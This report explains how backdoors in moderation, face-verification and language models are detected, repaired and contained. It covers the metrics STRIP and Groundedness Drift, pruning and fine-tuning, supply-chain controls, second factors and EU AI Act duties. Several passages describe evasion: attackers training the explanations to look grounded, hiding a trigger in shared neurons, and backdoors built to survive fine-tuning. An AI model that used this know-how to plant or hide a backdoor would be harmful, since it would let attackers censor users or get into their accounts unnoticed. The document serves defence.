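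*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) looks for images containing a trigger by checking whether the model's answer depends on the rest of the picture. The service blends copies of each incoming image with different clean images and runs the model on all the blends. Blends of an ordinary image, such as a handwritten 8, get many different labels, while nearly all blends of an image with the trigger get the attacker's label. STRIP measures this variation as entropy and flags images whose entropy is unusually low.

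Gao and colleagues tested STRIP on handwritten digits, road signs and small photos of objects. With a cut-off that wrongly rejected 1% of clean images, STRIP let through less than 1% of triggered images overall. The method doesn't need access to the model's weights, but the service has to run the model multiple times for each input.

STRIP assumes that the trigger works on any input and still works after blending. It also relies on clean images changing label when the service blends them. That is a poor assumption for an image moderator, because a harmless photo blended with other harmless photos should stay "harmless" every time. A platform could blend in harmful pictures instead and investigate any image that the model still calls harmless. In the master-key attack on face verification, the trigger is the attacker's own face, and blending in other faces might well destroy it. (Both points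 are inferences, since Gao and colleagues tested neither kind of system.)

### Comparing the label with the explanation

When a language model does the moderating, the service can ask it to explain its label. Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, use these explanations to screen inputs. Their method, Groundedness Drift, needs no access to the weights and no knowledge of the trigger. The service asks the model for a label and a one-sentence summary, r, then measures how much of the summary comes from the input, x:

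D(x) = 1 − max{G_lex(x, r), G_tfidf(x, r)}

G_lex is the share of the summary's words that also appear in the input, excluding words like "the" and "of" and a short list of words that are common in any explanation. G_tfidf is the highest cosine similarity between the summary and any clause of the input, with more weight given to words that are rare in other texts. A high D means the summary has little to do with the input.

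For example, without a trigger, a model might label the comment "The bus was late again and I missed the start of the film" harmless and summarise it as "The writer missed the film because the bus was late". Four of the summary's five content words (missed, film, bus and late) are in the comment, so G_lex is 0.8 and D is at most 0.2. A trigger might make the model label the same comment toxic, with the summary "This insults a group of people". None of that summary's content words are in the comment, so D is close to 1.

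The service sets a separate threshold for each label:

τ(y) = the 95th percentile of D among clean examples that the model labels y

It flags an input if D is above the threshold for the label the model gave. Liu and Zou used 256 clean examples and sorted them by the model's label, not the correct one, because a live service doesn't know the correct label of a new post. If the examples split evenly between two labels, about six of the 128 with each label are above that label's threshold. If the model labels only 20 of the 256 toxic, the threshold for "toxic" depends on one or two comments. A platform where abuse is rare should therefore choose a balanced set instead of a random sample.

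Liu and Zou planted backdoors in two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, by poisoning 10% of the training data. One of their five datasets contained online comments labelled for toxicity. Before screening, the triggers worked on at least 98.7% of these comments. The table shows how many triggered comments still got the attacker's label without being flagged.

| Trigger | Groundedness Drift, Qwen | Groundedness Drift, Mistral | ONION score, Qwen |
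|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 1.3% | 1.3% | 67.7% |
| Added sentence | 1.4% | 1.4% | 97.3% |
| Pair of rare words | 1.6% | 1.3% | 80.0% |
| Sentence that suits its context | 1.9% | 1.3% | 98.2% |

Groundedness Drift wrongly flagged 2.5% to 3.7% of clean comments, and ONION flagged 5%. Liu and Zou used ONION's score to reject whole texts instead of deleting words, so the last column isn't comparable with Qi and colleagues' results. Even so, Groundedness Drift did far better at a lower false positive rate.

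These backdoors made the model call harmless comments toxic, which is what a censor would want. The study doesn't show how well the method catches abuse that a trigger makes the model call harmless. That may be harder, because an accurate explanation of a harmless label could be "contains no insults or threats", which also shares few words with the post. The film-review results are somewhat reassuring, because those backdoors turned negative reviews positive and less than 1% of the triggered reviews got through.

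It's also unclear how the thresholds for the table were set. The main text says that Groundedness Drift used only the 256 calibration examples, but an appendix describes choosing every method's threshold afterwards from the clean test examples. If the appendix is right, the false positive rate in a live service could be somewhat higher than the table shows.

The method didn't always work, even against attackers who didn't try to evade it. On news articles, 50% of the attacks that used a contextual sentence got past it on Qwen, compared with 1% on Mistral. Liu and Zou attribute the difference to how Qwen writes its explanations. A platform would therefore have to test the method on its own model, and couldn't use it on a BERT-style classifier that returns only a score.

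### An attacker who trains the explanations too

An attacker who knows about Groundedness Drift can train the model to give the wrong label together with an explanation that uses words from the input. Liu and Zou tested this by having Qwen sort news articles by topic. Groundedness Drift separated triggered articles from clean ones little or no better than guessing, with a ROC-AUC between 0.37 and 0.57. When set to flag 10% of clean articles, it missed 69% to 92% of the attacks.

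They also built a stronger audit, Unsupported Groundedness, for inputs that pass the first check. The model has to quote the exact passages that support its label. The service then runs the model again on several versions of the input:

- the quoted passages alone, which should get the same label if they really support it
- the input without those passages, which should be less likely to get that label
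- separate parts of the input, such as the headline and the first sentence, which should mostly agree with the label

If a trigger makes the model label a football report "science", the headline and most of the sentences would still look like sport on their own, and this disagreement would raise the suspicion score.

The stronger audit helped, but 46–63% of the attacks still got through at a 10% false positive rate. Allowing a 20% false positive rate only reduced this to 43–51%. The audit also needed about nine or ten model calls for a typical clean article, while Groundedness Drift needed one.

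The audit's main weakness is that the backdoored model checks its own evidence. If the quoted passage contains the trigger, the passage alone may well produce the attacker's label, which the audit will count as support. Liu and Zou conclude that the remaining success rate is too high for automatic blocking. They mention an independent second model as a possible remedy, though it would cost more. The adaptive test covered only news topics and one language model, so the result for toxicity could be better or worse.

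### A million posts a day

A false positive rate that looks low in an experiment can be unmanageable on a platform. If a platform screens a million posts a day and wrongly flags 3% of the clean ones, it sends about 30,000 harmless posts to review. At one minute per post, reviewing them takes 500 hours, which requires more than 60 people working eight-hour shifts.

Nearly all of that work would find nothing. If ten of the million posts carry a trigger and the screen catches all ten, only about one in 3,000 flagged posts is an attack. A better detection rate can't change this, so the platform has to reduce the false positive rate or screen fewer posts. For instance, it could screen only posts that are about to reach a large audience. If 20,000 posts a day qualify, a 3% false positive rate produces 600 false alarms.

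Reviewers might also learn to dismiss the alarms, since someone who has just read 2,999 false ones may dismiss a real one too. But they can still remove a plainly abusive post without recognising the trigger.

A bank can tolerate a higher rate because its false alarms are easier to resolve. With 50,000 face logins a day and a 1% false positive rate, it would have to ask 500 customers to take another picture or confirm the login some other way. Most would do this within a minute, and the bank wouldn't need any reviewers.

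### Detecting and neutralising triggers in face images

*From Detection to Correction* describes TrueBiometric, a method that looks for a trigger in a face image and then tries to cancel it with noise. It sends the image to five commercial vision-language models, which can answer questions about a picture. Each gets the same request to look for anything suspicious, such as a sticker, unnatural makeup, or glasses that seem digitally added. The system flags the image if at least three models report something.

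The researchers tested 100 images from each of three datasets. Two contained celebrities and other public figures, and the third contained objects such as birds and aeroplanes. The vote caught every poisoned image and wrongly flagged these shares of the clean ones:

| Dataset | Poisoned images caught | Clean images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PubFig (faces) | 10 of 10 | 5.6% |
| LFW (faces) | 17 of 17 | 1.2% |
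| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 10 of 10 | 2.2% |

All 27 poisoned face images were caught, but with so few images, the true detection rate could be as low as about 87%. The voting models varied a lot. On PubFig, one wrongly flagged 48% of the clean images and missed three of the ten poisoned ones, while another made no mistakes. The best model alone therefore did better than the vote, but a service might not know in advance which model is best.

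This kind of screen can work without anyone knowing which trigger the attacker chose, but only if the trigger looks unusual. A master face doesn't, and real glasses on a real person might also look normal to all five models. The screen would have to accept ordinary makeup and glasses, or it would reject many honest customers. A bank would also have to send its customers' face images to several outside companies, and the researchers acknowledge that delays and privacy limits are a practical problem.

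The second stage changes the pixels of a flagged image in 200 small steps until a classifier recognises the person correctly. According to the paper, this worked on all the poisoned images and left the classifier's predictions on clean images unchanged. The largest change to any pixel averaged 22% of the full brightness range on PubFig and 33% on LFW, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the changes are imperceptible.

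The 100% figure doesn't show that the method would work at a login. To choose the changes, the algorithm needs the image's correct label, but at a login the service doesn't yet know who is in front of the camera. If it used the claimed identity instead, it would make an impostor's photo more likely to be classified as the customer, much as an adversarial example does. The recovery test also used a classifier trained only on clean data, and a service that had one could use it in place of the backdoored classifier.

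The detection stage is more useful on its own. If the vote flags a login, the service can ask the person to take off the accessory and try again, which removes the trigger without any noise.

### Pruning the neurons that only the trigger uses

Repair means trying to remove the backdoor from the model itself. Rounding the weights gave unpredictable results in the tests described earlier, and the methods with provable guarantees need far more accurate models than those used in moderation, so a service would usually try pruning or fine-tuning.

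Pruning deletes neurons, the units that make up a network. In the best-known version, fine-pruning, the service runs clean inputs through the model and measures how active each neuron is. It deletes neurons, starting with the least active, until accuracy on clean inputs has fallen by a set amount. It then trains the model briefly on clean data to recover the lost accuracy.

Pruning works if the backdoor has its own neurons. In the toy model from the first section, z = 4h − 9t, the neuron that computes t is inactive on every clean post, so pruning removes it early and leaves z = 4h, the clean model.

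It fails if the trigger uses the same neurons as ordinary inputs. Suppose two neurons both compute h − 2.25t, and the model adds them with a weight of 2 each:

z = 2(h − 2.25t) + 2(h − 2.25t) = 4h − 9t

The model gives the same answers as before, but both neurons are now active on every post, so neither looks suspicious. Deleting one leaves z = 2h − 4.5t. A harmful post with the trigger then has z = −2.5 and a score of 7.6%, so the platform still publishes it. If both are deleted, the model can no longer classify posts.

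*Temporal Poisoning* (2026) reports this problem in spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in brief pulses. The attacker poisoned the data without changing any labels. The researchers pruned the network until clean accuracy fell by four percentage points, but the backdoor's success rate either stayed the same or fell by amounts they attributed to chance. They explain that the model learned the trigger with neurons it also used for normal inputs.

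An attacker who controls the weights can arrange this deliberately. In *DF-LoGiT* (2026), fine-pruning removed 644 neurons from a backdoored image model, and clean accuracy fell from 78.9% to 74.4%. Brief training on clean data raised accuracy to 79.6%, but the backdoor still worked between 92.5% and 100% of the time. An owner who checked only accuracy would have thought the repair had worked.

Training a pruned model on clean data can restore a weakened backdoor. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) tested pruning guided by an estimate of how the trigger affects the network. In two cases, 56% and 70% of the attacks still worked after pruning. Training on clean data afterwards often raised the success rate, in one case to 100%.

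The toy model with two neurons shows how this can happen. Pruning one neuron halves the score on clean posts from 4h to 2h. Training can restore it by doubling the remaining neuron's weight from 2 to 4, which makes the score 4(h − 2.25t), or 4h − 9t. Every clean post then has its original score, and the backdoor is as strong as it was before pruning.

### Fine-tuning on clean data

A service can also skip the pruning and fine-tune the whole model on clean examples. Doing this to z = 4h − 9t would achieve nothing, because the gradient for the trigger's weight is

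(p − y) × t

where p is the model's score and y is 1 for a harmful post and 0 for a harmless one. Every clean post has t = 0, so the gradient is zero and the weight stays at −9. Fine-tuning works better when the backdoor shares weights with normal tasks, because changes that suit clean inputs can then disturb the response to the trigger. It may therefore succeed in some of the cases where pruning fails.

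Results from text classifiers fit this explanation fairly well. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned their backdoored BERT models on clean data, then tested them. On offensive tweets, a rare-word trigger still worked 99% of the time, compared with 100% before fine-tuning. On film reviews, the success rate of a common-word trigger fell from 93% to 66%, in line with Kurita and colleagues' warning about common words.

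*Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) reports that fine-tuning methods have generally outperformed pruning, but lose more effectiveness when clean data is scarce. They also have trouble restoring the right answer. A repaired face-identification model may no longer return the attacker's target but still return the wrong person. This matters less in moderation, where a harmful post that is no longer labeled "harmless" can only be labeled "harmful".

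Whether fine-tuning removes a backdoor can depend on details that a service has no way of judging. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) applied fine-tuning with the same settings to image classifiers from two setups, and counted a repair as successful if the trigger then worked at most 5% of the time. Fine-tuning succeeded on all 11 models from one setup but on only one of eight from the other. The setups used similar networks and the same kind of trigger, but differed in the poisoning rate and other training details. A high success rate in a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning will clean a particular model.

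Xu and colleagues also measured how much accuracy models lose when they are repaired but have no working backdoor. They trained "twins" of backdoored models with at most ten poisoned images, too few for a working backdoor, and repaired them in the same way. Fine-tuning reduced the twins' accuracy by only 0.13 percentage points, while the most damaging method that left them usable reduced it by 5.7 points. A platform that repaired every downloaded model as a precaution would face such losses on most of them, since most are presumably clean.

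Fine-pruning lowers accuracy much more when the defender has little clean data. On models without a backdoor, accuracy fell by 3.8 points when the defender had clean data equal to 1% of the training set, but by only 0.3 points with the whole set. A small platform that downloads a model because it has little data of its own would see a loss near the high end of that range.

*LoRA as Oracle* (2026) shows a similar trade-off in a comparison that gave every method clean data equal to 5% of the training set. Fine-pruning kept most of the accuracy but left the backdoor working about 32% of the time. Two other repair methods weakened the backdoor more but left clean accuracy at 55% and 65%. The paper's own method had the best accuracy, but the backdoor still worked 20% of the time. That would be a poor result for a moderation service, because an attacker can keep posting until the trigger works.

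An attacker can also design a backdoor to survive fine-tuning. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, found that ordinary backdoors in language models lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness after several rounds of clean fine-tuning, while one designed to persist kept over 99%.

Repair is harder for face and voice services because fine-tuning an embedding network changes the embeddings it produces, so customers may no longer match the ones stored when they enrolled. A bank that has kept the enrolment photos can compute new embeddings from them. If it has kept only the embeddings, it may have to ask every customer to enrol again, which makes repairing the model as a precaution much less attractive.

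### Repairing a model with a trigger that someone has caught

Repair gets much easier once the service has caught a triggered input. In the toy model, a harmful post with the trigger scores 0.7%. If a reviewer labels the post "harmful" and adds it to the training data, the post has a loss of 5.0 and a gradient of about −1 for the trigger's weight. Training on a few such posts raises that weight from −9. Once it is above −4, harmful posts with the trigger score over 50%, and the platform removes them.

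The service can also test this repair, which it couldn't do with only clean data. If it can work out which part of a caught post is the trigger, it can add that trigger to other harmful posts and count how many the repaired model still misses. If it can't, it can test the model on caught posts kept out of training, provided it has enough of them. A screen that misses many attacks can therefore still be useful if the attacker reuses the same trigger often enough and the service keeps the posts the screen catches.

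The repair may fix only the trigger that was caught. If the attacker planted a second one, the repair would give its weight no more training signal than before. A signature backdoor like the one Goldwasser and colleagues describe would be even harder to repair, because the caught signature works only for the post it came with.

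## How can a service limit the damage from a backdoor it has not found?

Detection and repair can both fail, so a service also needs protections that work when nobody knows whether its model has a backdoor. It can make a backdoor harder to plant, and it can limit the damage from a working trigger by requiring each post or login to pass some check besides the model.

### Controls on data and models

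To defend against targeted poisoning, NIST suggests controlling who can access the training data, cleaning and validating the data, and keeping evidence of where each dataset came from and that nobody has altered it. These controls also make sense against a backdoor that comes from poisoned data. Bowers and colleagues also suggest that AI companies restrict which employees can access a classifier's training data.

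Limiting each supplier to a small share of the data gives little protection, because the number of poisoned examples needed to plant a backdoor doesn't grow with the dataset. A supplier who provides 1% of a 100,000-example dataset contributes 1,000 examples, about 30 times the 32 that were enough in the main experiments.

A service can also require a second person to approve every change to the data, the training code or the model file. This stops an employee who acts alone, as long as the software enforces the rule. But a reviewer who receives thousands of new labels can't read them all carefully. An independent classifier could label the same examples, so that the reviewer checks only those where the labels differ.

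Suppose a batch of 10,000 examples contains 50 harmful posts labeled "harmless". If the independent classifier disagrees with 4% of the honest labels and all 50 of the false ones, the reviewer has to read about 450 posts, of which one in nine is poisoned. Bowers and colleagues left automated review of whole datasets to future work, so these numbers only illustrate how much the method might reduce the reviewer's reading. The method would miss poisoned posts whose labels are correct, and it fails if the independent classifier has learned the same trigger.

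To sign a model file, the publisher computes a short fingerprint of the file, called a hash, and signs the hash using the digital signatures described earlier. Before loading the model, the service recomputes the hash and checks the signature. If even one weight has changed, the hash will differ and the check will fail.

Checking a publisher's signature before loading a model stops an intruder who takes over the publisher's hub account and replaces the model, unless the intruder also has the signing key. A service can also sign the models it has approved and refuse to load any others, which prevents an employee from quietly swapping the live file. But a signature proves only who published a model. A publisher who doesn't know that its training data was poisoned will sign the backdoored model.

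| Control | What it stops | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted access to training data | Most employees, and intruders who use their accounts | People whose jobs require access; outside suppliers |
| Approval by a second person | An insider acting alone | Two insiders working together; bad labels that look like honest mistakes |
| Records of origin | Data and models from unknown sources | Poison from a source the service trusts |
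| Signed model files | Changes made after signing | A backdoor planted before signing; theft of the signing key |

If a service retrains on what users send it, attackers can also add harmful examples to its training data. NIST describes several large-scale efforts to poison Gmail's spam filter by sending millions of emails. In another case, someone submitted many similar samples of one ransomware family so that the malware-checking service VirusTotal would misclassify it. NIST doesn't say that any of these attacks planted a trigger, but they all relied on the service updating its model with new submissions. A platform can hold user submissions for review before training on them, and limit how many it accepts from connected accounts.

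These controls give much less protection to a company that buys a finished model, because the supplier controls the data, the code and the signature. NIST calls designing models that can withstand supply-chain poisoning a critical open problem. It suggests that methods for mathematically verifying programs might help, but notes that the randomness in training makes verification harder.

### When a second classifier helps

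In an earlier example, an independent second model reduced the share of triggered posts that got through from 97% to 9.7%. That calculation assumed that the second model had no backdoor. Suppose there is one chance in five that both models have the same backdoor, and that the second then misses everything the first misses. The expected share rises to

0.97 × (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 27%

The real share would be either about 10% or 97%, and the platform wouldn't know which.

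The second classifier shouldn't share training data, a base model or a supplier with the first, because any of these could put a backdoor in both. For example, a dishonest employee at a shared supplier could tamper with every model the company sells. A platform has to ask its vendors about this, because two of them may have adapted the same free model.

The platform can also destroy this independence by accident. If it trains the second model on every approved post as a "harmless" example, that model will learn the same mistake from the triggered posts that the first model let through, and a few dozen of these posts might be enough.

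A second network can be even more effective in a face check, where the service can require both networks to match the face. Suppose a master face matches 96% of customers in the backdoored network, and a second network without the backdoor wrongly matches one stranger in 10,000. The impostor would then pass both comparisons for only about one customer in 10,000. However, the service would also reject more of its real customers. If each network independently rejects 1% of them, about 2% will fail at least one comparison.

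A platform that trains its own models can make them partly independent of each other even with a single dataset. NIST lists defences that split the training data into separate parts, train one model on each and combine their predictions. Suppose 11 models vote on whether to publish a harmful post, and all of them would normally recognise it as harmful. An attacker has to change six votes to get it published. Each poisoned example is in only one part and can affect only one model, so five poisoned examples can't change the result, whatever they contain.

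The practical protection may be much greater than that guarantee. If each model needs about 32 poisoned examples and the attacker can't choose which part they go into, the attacker would need roughly 350 in total. This estimate applies Bowers and colleagues' result to a setting they didn't test. But each model learns from only one eleventh of the data, which usually makes it less accurate. The guarantee also doesn't extend beyond the training data. If all 11 models start from the same backdoored download, they may all give the attacker's answer.

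### Catching triggered posts after publication

People can still recognise and report abuse when a trigger fools the classifier. If one reader in 1,000 reports an abusive post, there is a 39% chance of at least one report after 500 people have read it, and a 95% chance after 3,000. User reports therefore work fairly well against public harassment, but they may not help at all in a private group whose members want the material.

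The platform also has to send the reports to a person or an independent model. If the backdoored classifier screens the reports, it will score the reported post as harmless again.

A platform can use account-level signals that a trigger in a post doesn't change, such as the account's age, how quickly it posts, its earlier violations, and whether it shares a device with banned accounts. A platform can also look for accounts whose posts attract many reports but always get very low harm scores. An attacker can weaken these signals by spreading the posts over many new accounts, though creating those accounts takes effort and may itself look suspicious.

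Random human review works no matter how many accounts the attacker uses. If reviewers read a random share r of approved posts, the chance that they see at least one of an attacker's n triggered posts is

1 − (1 − r)^n

If reviewers read 2% of approved posts and recognise every harmful post they read, they have an 87% chance of catching at least one of an attacker's 100 triggered posts. The chance is 18% for ten posts and 98% for 200. If reviewers recognise only 80% of the harmful posts they read, the chance for 100 posts falls to 80%.

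The sample has to include posts that the classifier scores as completely safe, not just borderline cases, because a trigger can push a post's score very low.

For a platform that approves a million posts a day, a 2% sample means 20,000 reviews. At one minute each, that takes about 42 people working eight-hour shifts. If the platform can review only 2,000 posts a day, the chance of seeing at least one of the 100 triggered posts falls to 18%. The platform could give widely read posts a higher chance of review, because they can do more harm, while still giving every post some chance.

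A reviewer could see a triggered post and not recognize the backdoor, because ordinary mistakes also let harmful posts through. If one approved post in 1,000 is harmful because of such a mistake, the 20,000 reviews will turn up about 20 of these. Reviewers should start with plainly abusive posts that received extremely low scores, then delete one phrase at a time and rescore each version. In the toy example, deleting the trigger would raise the score from 0.7% to 98.2%. This would work less well if the trigger were a writing style, which is spread over the whole text.

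Random review does little against someone who needs only one success, such as a person who wants an AI system's help with a biological weapon. A 2% sample has a 2% chance of including any particular conversation. An independent second classifier that checks every conversation would give an AI company more protection.

### A second factor for face and voice checks

A bank can require a device key as well as a face. The customer's phone holds a private signing key, and the bank stores the matching public key. At each login, the bank sends a new random number, the phone signs it, and the bank checks the signature. This step doesn't use a trained classifier, so a trigger in front of the camera has no effect on it.

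Suppose a bank has 100,000 customers and a master face matches 96% of them. If a face alone is enough to log in, an attacker can get into 96,000 accounts remotely. If each login also requires the customer's phone, an attacker who has stolen 20 phones can get into about 19 accounts.

NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), allow biometrics only in this supporting role. NIST writes the guidelines for US government agencies, but other organisations also use them. Biometric Update reported in 2026 that the Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services, had published criteria for the new version.

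| NIST's rule | Effect on an attacker with a working trigger |
|---|---|
| Biometrics must be combined with a physical device that contains a secret | The attacker also needs the customer's device |
| Customers must always have a non-biometric option | The service can switch off a suspect face model without locking everyone out |
| At most one stranger in 10,000 may match, in every demographic group | None, because this rate applies to impostors who make no special effort |
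| Face checks must include a liveness test, which should accept fewer than 7% of fakes | The test stops most photos of a master face, but not its owner in person |
| Services must not use voice comparison | A backdoored voice model can't let anyone in |
| After ten failed attempts in a row, each new attempt must wait at least 30 seconds, and biometric login must stop after 100 | Attacks that need many tries take longer |

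The limit on attempts is high enough that an attack needing 20 tries could still finish in about five minutes. A bank may want a lower limit, which NIST allows.

NIST also recommends comparing faces on the customer's own device, because an attack on a central server can affect more people. The phone then lets the customer use the private key stored on it only if the phone's face check succeeds. If the phone's face model has a backdoor, a thief who knows the trigger can unlock a stolen phone, but has to steal a phone for each account.

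This protection disappears if a customer can replace the registered device with a face check alone. Customers lose phones, and the bank must be able to register new ones. If it accepts a selfie as proof, an attacker with the trigger can register their own phone in the customer's name and then pass both checks. Opening an account leaves a similar gap because the applicant doesn't have a registered device yet. For large loans, the bank could have a person compare the selfie with the identity document.

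### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires protection against poisoning only for systems it classifies as high-risk. For these systems, *Article 15* requires, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the training data and on pre-trained components. It also lists backup plans as one way to make a system robust. If a system keeps learning while in use, its developer must reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later decisions, as could happen if a moderation system trained on every approved post.

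A draft European standard, *prEN 18282*, covers organisational and technical measures to protect high-risk systems from these attacks. *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, an earlier European Commission report on the proposed Act, says the cybersecurity requirement applies to the AI system as a whole. On that reading, a second factor or an independent classifier could help a developer comply, even though neither changes the model.

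This duty probably doesn't cover most of the systems discussed so far. The Act's high-risk list covers remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement. The European Commission's *Recital 17* page explains that this excludes verification, and its *Biometrics* page places phone unlocking and bank logins outside the category. The *Biometrics* page also says that a content moderation tool isn't high-risk under the entry for biometric categorisation, because the tool doesn't sort content by biometric data.

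A system that searches stadium camera footage for an offender is covered, so its developer would have to consider a backdoor that hides a chosen person. But a camera at the stadium entrance isn't covered if visitors have to step in front of it to be checked against a list of banned people.

The Commission's guidelines on high-risk classification were a draft in July 2026, according to the law firm Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, so the examples could change. Other entries on the high-risk list could also cover particular uses.

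The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets a starting date of 2 December 2027 for the uses on this list and 2 August 2028 for AI systems that are high-risk because of EU product rules. The rules apply to a system already in use before its starting date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

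A bank or platform not covered by the Act's high-risk rules can still require similar measures in its supplier contracts, such as keeping training records and reporting any suspected poisoning.

### After a service discovers a backdoor

A service with good evidence of a backdoor should stop using the model for decisions but keep a copy of it, the training data and the logs as evidence. Returning to the previous version may not help, because it may have the same backdoor. A platform needs an independent model ready, or enough reviewers to check the riskiest posts while it finds one. A bank can switch its customers to a non-biometric login.

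The service also has to recheck past decisions. A platform that approves a million posts a day has about 30 million from the past month. An independent classifier that processes 1,000 posts a second could score them in just over eight hours. But if it wrongly flags 3% of them, reviewers would get about 900,000 false alarms.

If the trigger is a known phrase, a text search will produce a much shorter list. Otherwise, the platform can start with posts that the old model scored as almost certainly harmless and the new one scores as almost certainly harmful. It should also recheck removed posts, because someone may have used a trigger to censor harmless ones.

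A bank can ask people to compare its stored selfies with the identity documents. Past logins are harder to check because the pictures may no longer exist. NIST requires services to erase login samples soon after use, which protects customers' privacy. Investigators can instead look for one device that logged in to many accounts, recently replaced phones, and payments that customers dispute.

Tracing the source depends on the records the service kept before the attack. If it trained the model itself, it can narrow down the source in four steps:

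1. Compare the hash of the live model file with the hash of the approved one. If they differ, someone changed or replaced the file after approval.
2. If they match, retrain the model from the recorded data, code and base model. If the trigger no longer works, someone may have tampered with the original training run.
3. If the trigger still works, retrain from an independent base model. If that stops the trigger from working, the original base model is the likely source.
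4. If it doesn't, train on half of the data suppliers' examples at a time to find which half contains the poison, then split that half again.

If one of 16 suppliers contributed the poison, the last step takes four rounds. Training is partly random, so the service may need to repeat some runs before trusting the results. The search can also give misleading results if two suppliers contributed poison, or if a malicious change to the training code remains in the recorded copy.

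NIST describes a more precise approach called poison forensics, which traces an attack caught in use back to the malicious training examples. Once the service has found those examples, it should inspect all other data from the same source before retraining.

A company that bought the finished model can usually carry out only the first step and needs the supplier's help with the rest. The supplier's other customers may have the same backdoor, so they need a warning too.
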